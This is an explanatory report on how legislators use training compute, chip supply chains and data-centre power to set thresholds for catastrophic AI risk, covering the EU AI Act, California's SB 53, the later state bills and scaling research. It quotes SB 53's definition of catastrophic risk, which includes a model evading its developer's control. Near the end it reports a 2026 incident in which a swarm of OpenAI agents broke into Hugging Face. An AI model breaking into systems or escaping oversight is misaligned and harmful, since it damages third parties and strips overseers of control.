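# Using AI chip supply chains and computing power to set thresholds for catastrophic risk

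## What do chips and data centres have to do with rules on catastrophic AI risk?

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules against the worst harms that artificial intelligence could cause, and researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties with the same aim. Such rules must identify the few developers they apply to, and several do so by computing power. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. This process is called training, and the total number of arithmetic operations it takes is the model's training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres with large power supplies, so some proposals count the chips or the data centres.

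California's SB 53 shows what harms such a rule is meant to prevent. The law applies from 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the statute identifies them by training compute. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a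 cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The harm must also come from a single incident, so many small frauds would not together count as a catastrophe under the law.

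Nobody can measure a model's catastrophic risk directly, because it concerns events that have not happened, and their likelihood depends on who gets hold of the model and how well society can defend itself. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where a long record of accidents lets engineers quantify risk. They argue that testing a model for dangerous abilities helps, but that testers find only the failures they think to look for. Regulators therefore use a proxy, something measurable that tends to rise with the danger. The European Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but still treat it as the best approach for now, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports. The reasons for choosing compute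 have more to do with what an outsider can measure than with how accurate a proxy it is.

### The case for compute

The fullest statement of those reasons is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. The group assessed how easily an outsider could detect, withhold and count each one, and how few suppliers control it. They graded compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any.

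Large clusters (sets of chips linked closely enough to work on a single training run) can be detected because of their size. Amazon's cloud division announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Sastry and colleagues calculate would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Access to chips can be withheld because they are physical objects. Their owner can disconnect a user, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing power is also easier to count than talent, because chips come with published specifications and talent has no unit of measurement.

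The grades are the group's judgements, not measurements, and the paper itself raises some of the objections to them. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a satellite image of a big building does not show what is inside, and even confirming that a site is an AI data centre does not reveal which models run there. Training spread over many sites would be harder to spot than training in one place. Still, high-end AI chips for data centres are a narrow target. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

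Another advantage of compute is that it can be measured early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and have good reason to, because they need to budget for tens of thousands of processors. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until there is a model to test, and by then someone could already have stolen it. California's SB 53 also reflects a preference for measures known before training. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Few measures other than compute would do well on all three criteria.

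### Operations, and operations per second

All of these rules are based on the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure how much computation is done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or cluster does it, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

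FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. Some authors write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP and others write "FLOPS" for operations per second, so the two differ only by a capital letter. Rules and proposals also use both quantities. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on a cluster and 10^25 FLOP on a training run. 10^20 FLOP/s is the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s, and a cluster of that speed, if it could run at full speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in under 28 hours. Mistaking the speed limit for a limit on total work would make it seem a hundred thousand times stricter than the training limit, and would mean banning anything beyond four days on a single A100.

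A training total can be estimated in two ways, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out in detail. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more careful calculation, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives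 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simpler estimate is about 6% too low.

The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a real training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive or for other calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a large run.

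In some models, only a fraction of the parameters are used for any given token, and the formula must count only those. The hardware method can be wrong by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong number format, because a chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it exposes fewer trade secrets, but they want developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

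### From a number in a statute to a building

The hardware formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a legal threshold into the size of a data centre. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would therefore take about 29,000 chips.

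*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 chip is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so each one accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, and 29,000 of them for about 40 megawatts.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
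| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |

These figures are rounded and depend heavily on the assumptions. The run in the top row would need 58,000 chips at 20% utilisation but about 19,000 at 60%, and training with 8-bit numbers could halve the count. The power figure may also be low. The server rating that Sastry and colleagues use, 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, gives 37 megawatts for 29,000 chips before counting networking or cooling. Costs vary just as much with the assumptions. At the rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assume, the run in the top row costs about $125 million, but their own estimate for 10^26 operations is $70 million because they expect more work from each chip.

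The assumption about training time is the loosest. A developer willing to wait a year could reach 10^26 FLOP with 8,000 chips, while the 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had running in Memphis in July 2024 could reach it in about 29 days. A limit on total operations therefore does not correspond to any one cluster size, and knowing the size of a cluster is not enough to tell how much training its owner has done.

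By the end of 2025 the industry had sold chips with the combined processing speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A run at California's threshold would occupy 29,000 chips, or roughly one in 700.

### Where the chips come from

The chips pass through a long chain of manufacture before anyone can train a model on them, and some links have a single supplier.

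The supply chain for AI chips starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that produce it. Sastry and colleagues reported this in 2024, and *ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build* (Ehsan, 2026) still described ASML as the sole maker in October 2026, with demand exceeding its capacity through 2028. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026) put its record sales at €11.7 billion.

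Chip factories buy these machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced chip production, by Epoch AI's estimate. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025. Much of the rest goes into products such as phones.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough. Three companies make it. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, reported that Samsung had 33% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix, also South Korean, had 50% and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (the total is 101% because of rounding). SK hynix had 58% a quarter earlier, so shares can shift quickly even when the suppliers stay the same.

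Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that TSMC essentially controls the capacity for CoWoS, the leading packaging method. AI takes a larger share of packaging and memory than of any other part of the supply chain, and the same four designers took more than 90% of both in 2025. Packaging orders would therefore be a much better guide to how many AI chips are on the way than the total output of TSMC's factories.

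Those four designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The main Chinese designer is Huawei. Although design comes before fabrication, the designers also place the orders and, in most cases, sell the finished chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. That figure excludes the chips Google and Amazon have made for their own use. Epoch AI's methodology lists partners that help with those chips, such as Broadcom for Google and Marvell and Alchip for Amazon.

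More companies are involved once the chips are made. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro build them into servers, often eight to a machine, and data-centre operators install them by the thousand. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers whose models attract the most concern often rent computing power from these companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A regulator who wants to know about a training run may therefore be able to ask both the company that trains the model and the one that owns the machines.

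Electricity comes last in the supply chain, and no firm dominates it. A data centre buys power from the utility that serves its site or generates its own. The quantities are still large enough to notice. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City.

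### Signals, thresholds and triggers

Discussions of compute often confuse signals, thresholds and triggers. A signal is evidence that somebody could train a large model. ASML's order book and a new 40-megawatt grid connection in the desert are both signals. A threshold is a number on a scale, such as 10^26 FLOP. A trigger is a condition to which a law attaches consequences.

SB 53 applies to a developer once it has begun training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a report on the model by the day it deploys it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold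 at 10^25 operations. Above that, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross that threshold.

The size of the 40-megawatt site doesn't show that anyone is training a model near a threshold there. It may be used to answer customers' questions with models trained elsewhere, or rented out to dozens of firms that are nowhere near a threshold. Nor does crossing 10^26 operations show that a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and they would base most decisions about safety measures on the results of that closer look.

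## How did lawmakers arrive at 10^25 and 10^26 operations?

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. Companies training a model with more operations than that had to tell the federal government and show how they had tested it. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" because a developer who trained with whole-number arithmetic could otherwise have claimed to have used no floating-point operations. The state laws that followed kept the phrase.

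The order told the Commerce Department to define which models companies should report and to keep that definition current. The two figures applied only until the department did so, and the order did not explain where they came from. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that no model on the market had then crossed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The general threshold was roughly five times that and was meant for the next generation of models.

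President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any model above its general threshold of 10^26 operations had been released. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, and Epoch AI estimated that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model from 2023, used about six times that many.

The two American figures are the only thresholds in this history that vary with the kind of harm. A model trained on genetic sequences may help someone design a pathogen with far less computing power than a model needs to hold a conversation, so it makes sense to watch such models at a smaller size. But the order gave no reason for choosing a factor of a thousand rather than fifty or ten thousand.

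### Europe's lower number

Negotiators agreed on the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after the executive order, and set a threshold ten times lower. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Erben and colleagues set out.

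The Commission explained its choice of 10^25 in questions and answers published in December 2023. It said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood well enough what models of that size could do. A cautious regulator can reasonably set a threshold on the basis of unfamiliarity, but this reasoning doesn't include an estimate of how likely such a model is to cause a disaster.

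Europe therefore set its threshold just below the best existing models, while the United States set its own well above them. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B a week before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated what a training run of each size would cost. He assumed H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, which gives each chip about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 35 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the estimates to about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. Very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, but many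 had spent more than $10 million, including, Clark guessed, the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

Under the AI Act, a provider that notifies the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold can submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation describes the test as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In early 2024, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was almost by definition close to the best in the world. Rebuttal probably matters more each year, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models while the compute threshold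 stays fixed.

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as the reasons for doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Erben and colleagues recommended setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because it is hard to keep a compute figure tied to a fixed level of ability while algorithms improve. They added that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

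The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a separate, lower threshold for general-purpose models: 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Washington had used the same figure to mark possible biological danger. Providers of general-purpose models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but reaching this lower threshold does not trigger the systemic-risk duties. A consultation draft three months earlier had proposed 10^22. The Commission justified the final number as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for a model four hundred times the size.

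### California's number and its copies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the National Law Review reported. The law uses the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, which California's legislature had already borrowed for SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. These two thresholds nearly coincided, since Clark estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs $104 million.

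SB 53 replaced the test of training cost with a test of company revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in July 2025 that amendments had added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups. By the committee's September hearing, lawmakers had raised the threshold to answer opponents' concerns, and the final law set it at $500 million. Developers below that revenue are exempt from the law's stricter duties, such as the safety plan. Lawmakers' recorded reasons for the revenue test concern which companies could bear the burden, and a company's sales have no obvious bearing on whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

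The legislature knew this left a gap. It found, in the statute text reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for further legislation. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports another worry, that firms might stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold.

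Changing California's threshold takes a new law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust it, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, but the final text only allows the Department of Technology to recommend a new definition. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists this among its objections to using the law as a national model.

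Other American lawmakers still copied it. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar compute threshold, a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, and a provision for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the distillation provision with California's wording. Removing the distillation provision matters more for safety, because distillation can reproduce much of a large model's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. A capable distilled model can now fall outside the law's definition.

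Illinois followed with SB 315, which matches California's definition. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft adopts California's definition and would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. It also includes reporting duties and mandatory third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Nobody had formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

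| Rule | Date | Training compute | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force August 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider may rebut |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | July 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text |
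| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted by August 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California |

### Size and cost, or harm?

Every figure in the table is a whole power of ten, which suggests that nobody calculated it precisely. Research supports the general claim that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and the number of operations is a real measure of scale. But nothing in the record links a given level of ability to a given chance of catastrophe, or that chance to 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants Congress to order a new definition based on capabilities, slightly overstates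 the problem when it says there is "no strong technical basis" for any of these definitions.

The thresholds make more sense as a way to choose which companies a government wanted to hear from. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 operations covered the few developers who could soon spend around $100 million on one training run, and 10^25 covered the makers of the two or three best models. Both choices were sensible then, but they depended on prices and on how models ranked, which change much faster than statutes. The 10^26 threshold was once above every model, but Grok 3 had already crossed it when the American states adopted it between 2025 and 2026. No state appears to have recalculated it for the new circumstances.

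It is also unclear whether updates should raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to single out the 10 or 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues advise, the threshold has to rise as developers build larger ones. The Center for Data Innovation objects to 10^26 on similar grounds, citing forecasts that it will cover many more models by 2030 than intended. But if the aim is to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe, the threshold has to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Lawmakers could put off the choice in 2023, when the most advanced models and the possibly dangerous ones were the same few. By 2026 they no longer could, and much of the argument over lowering the threshold is about which of the two aims it should serve.

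### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. On 10 June 2026, the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. It would cover only developers that trained models above that threshold and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

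Anthropic justified the threshold by citing its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". This is closer to an argument from harm than any earlier justification, and it names the dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research that could make the others worse. But the framework doesn't explain which dangerous ability appears at 10^25 operations, or how confident the company is that none appears at 10^24. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

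In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked it on 17 October in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

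Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so a cutoff of 10^25 is about 100 times too low and would apply rules for the most advanced systems to much weaker ones. He also argued that small laboratories cannot afford the cost of complying, so a law proposed by a leading laboratory would protect it from competition (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

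Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's main answer on 4 December, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, Sacks's figure of 10^27 cannot describe the leading models in general, although it may describe those of other companies, which mostly keep their figures secret. McCandlish also replied to the charge of self-interest. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold would probably bring more of its models under the law and affect it more than most other developers. Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures to confirm this, but the argument does make the accusation of self-dealing harder to sustain.

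The small-firm objection mostly doesn't apply to the June framework. A startup could rent the computing for a 10^25 run for about $10 million at Clark's 2024 prices, and it would still have no obligations under the framework until its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual AI research spending passed $1 billion. The objection would be much stronger against a bill without those conditions. Sacks does have a point with the word "eventually", because as computing gets cheaper, almost any company with $500 million in AI revenue will be able to afford 10^25 operations. The compute threshold would then exclude hardly any company that trains its own models, and coverage would depend almost entirely on the revenue and spending tests. That might bring in a fair number of established software companies, but few startups.

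California moved next. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, known as the ASSURE Act, which would toughen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it. The strongest duties, among them independent evaluators whom the state would place inside the company, would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Using spending as the test in place of revenue would catch a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. (SB 27, a bill introduced alongside it, also uses 10^25, but only for developers that spend over $1 billion, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain.)

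Some of AB 1's requirements would apply to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever it spends. Sacks has a better case against these requirements than against Anthropic's framework, because a company that spent $10 million on a single run could have to comply with some of them. The burden would depend on which requirements apply to smaller developers. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects critics to accuse it of favouring the big laboratories. He answers that its meaningful restrictions fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and put them at a disadvantage.

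The case for reopening SB 53 within a year of its taking effect comes mostly from events in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside the law. Bauer-Kahan's office is more cautious, saying it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold for reporting. That caution seems right, because even with a lower compute threshold, SB 53 would treat a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it caused death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform may injure nobody.

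AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to a tenth of its current level. It would also cut the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 to one, according to a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's summary includes no calculation connecting the two changes. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it and wants its duties to reach more companies. The legislature can take up AB 1 when it returns in January 2027.

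## Does more training compute mean more danger?

A compute threshold can be used to identify dangerous models only if more training compute makes models more capable in general, more capable models are better at dangerous tasks, and that skill makes serious harm more likely. Heim and Koessler made this case in 2024. They acknowledged that compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, but still thought it was the best first filter available.

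Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like those of the US and EU would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some real problems but had misjudged the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the rules that use them. A threshold that only decides which models get closer scrutiny can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a ban. Those errors still matter because a model it misses may not get that scrutiny.

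### From compute to general ability

The evidence that compute buys ability comes mainly from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

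loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. E, about 1.69, is the loss that training cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, the fit implies that ten times more compute cuts the sum of these two terms by about 30%. Extrapolating the fit to the thresholds now in law gives a total loss of about 1.85 at 10^25 FLOP and about 1.80 at 10^26.

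The curve is smooth, so it gives no reason to pick either number. A small fall in loss can still matter a lot. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task on 8% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes on 61%. Ability at long tasks can therefore seem to appear suddenly even when accuracy on each step improves gradually. One of Hooker's main objections was that scaling laws predict loss well but are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler claimed only that lower loss tends to go with greater ability, a weaker claim that has held up.

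A scaling law also holds only for models trained in the same way, and developers use different methods. Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less compute but made fewer than half as many mistakes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where it scored about 87% and Falcon about 70%.

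DeepSeek-V3 also matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the two, so its presumption of systemic risk applies to the Meta model but not to the DeepSeek model. Developers ran many of these tests themselves, and some of the improvement may come from training data that resembles the test questions. Even so, a tenfold difference in compute is clearly not enough to tell which of two models made a few months apart is more capable. Newer pairs are harder to compare because the leading American laboratories generally keep their training compute secret.

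### More ability without a larger run

Part of the difference between Falcon and DeepSeek-V3 comes from algorithmic progress, or better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. These include better model designs, cleaner data and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The usual estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 collected more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction, from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term that lets parameters and data count for more as methods improve each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, falling to about a third each year. Their uncertainty range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the compute needed could have fallen by a factor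 of anywhere from five to less than two each year.

That estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said that the reinforcement learning for the resulting model and its successor, R1, took about 147,000 chip-hours. That is roughly 5% of the 2.8 million or so chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3.

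In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could improve a model as much as using five to 20 times more training compute. They still advised regulators to count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining and the later stages used little compute. Those stages usually took about 1% of the total and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases Heim and Koessler knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting each time seemed impractical.

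This advice is now out of date. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining. Lawmakers have mostly not followed the advice either. SB 53 counts compute from the developer's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and a recital of the EU's AI Act counts compute from all the methods a provider uses to improve a model before release. But DeepSeek's result shows that counting everything solves only part of the problem, because a training stage that adds just 5% to the total can turn a model that is weak at math into a strong one.

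Developers can also use more compute at inference, when the trained model is answering. The model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and choose among the results. When DeepSeek had its model answer each competition question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose again, from 71.0% to 86.7%. A thousand attempts of 30,000 tokens each by the same model take about 2 × 10^18 operations, assuming two operations per parameter per token. That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

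No threshold in force covers computing used at inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that all three attach duties only to training. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computing at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they probably overstate how much inference can replace training in general. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind found that extra computing at inference let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on mathematics problems that the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, more pretraining worked better.

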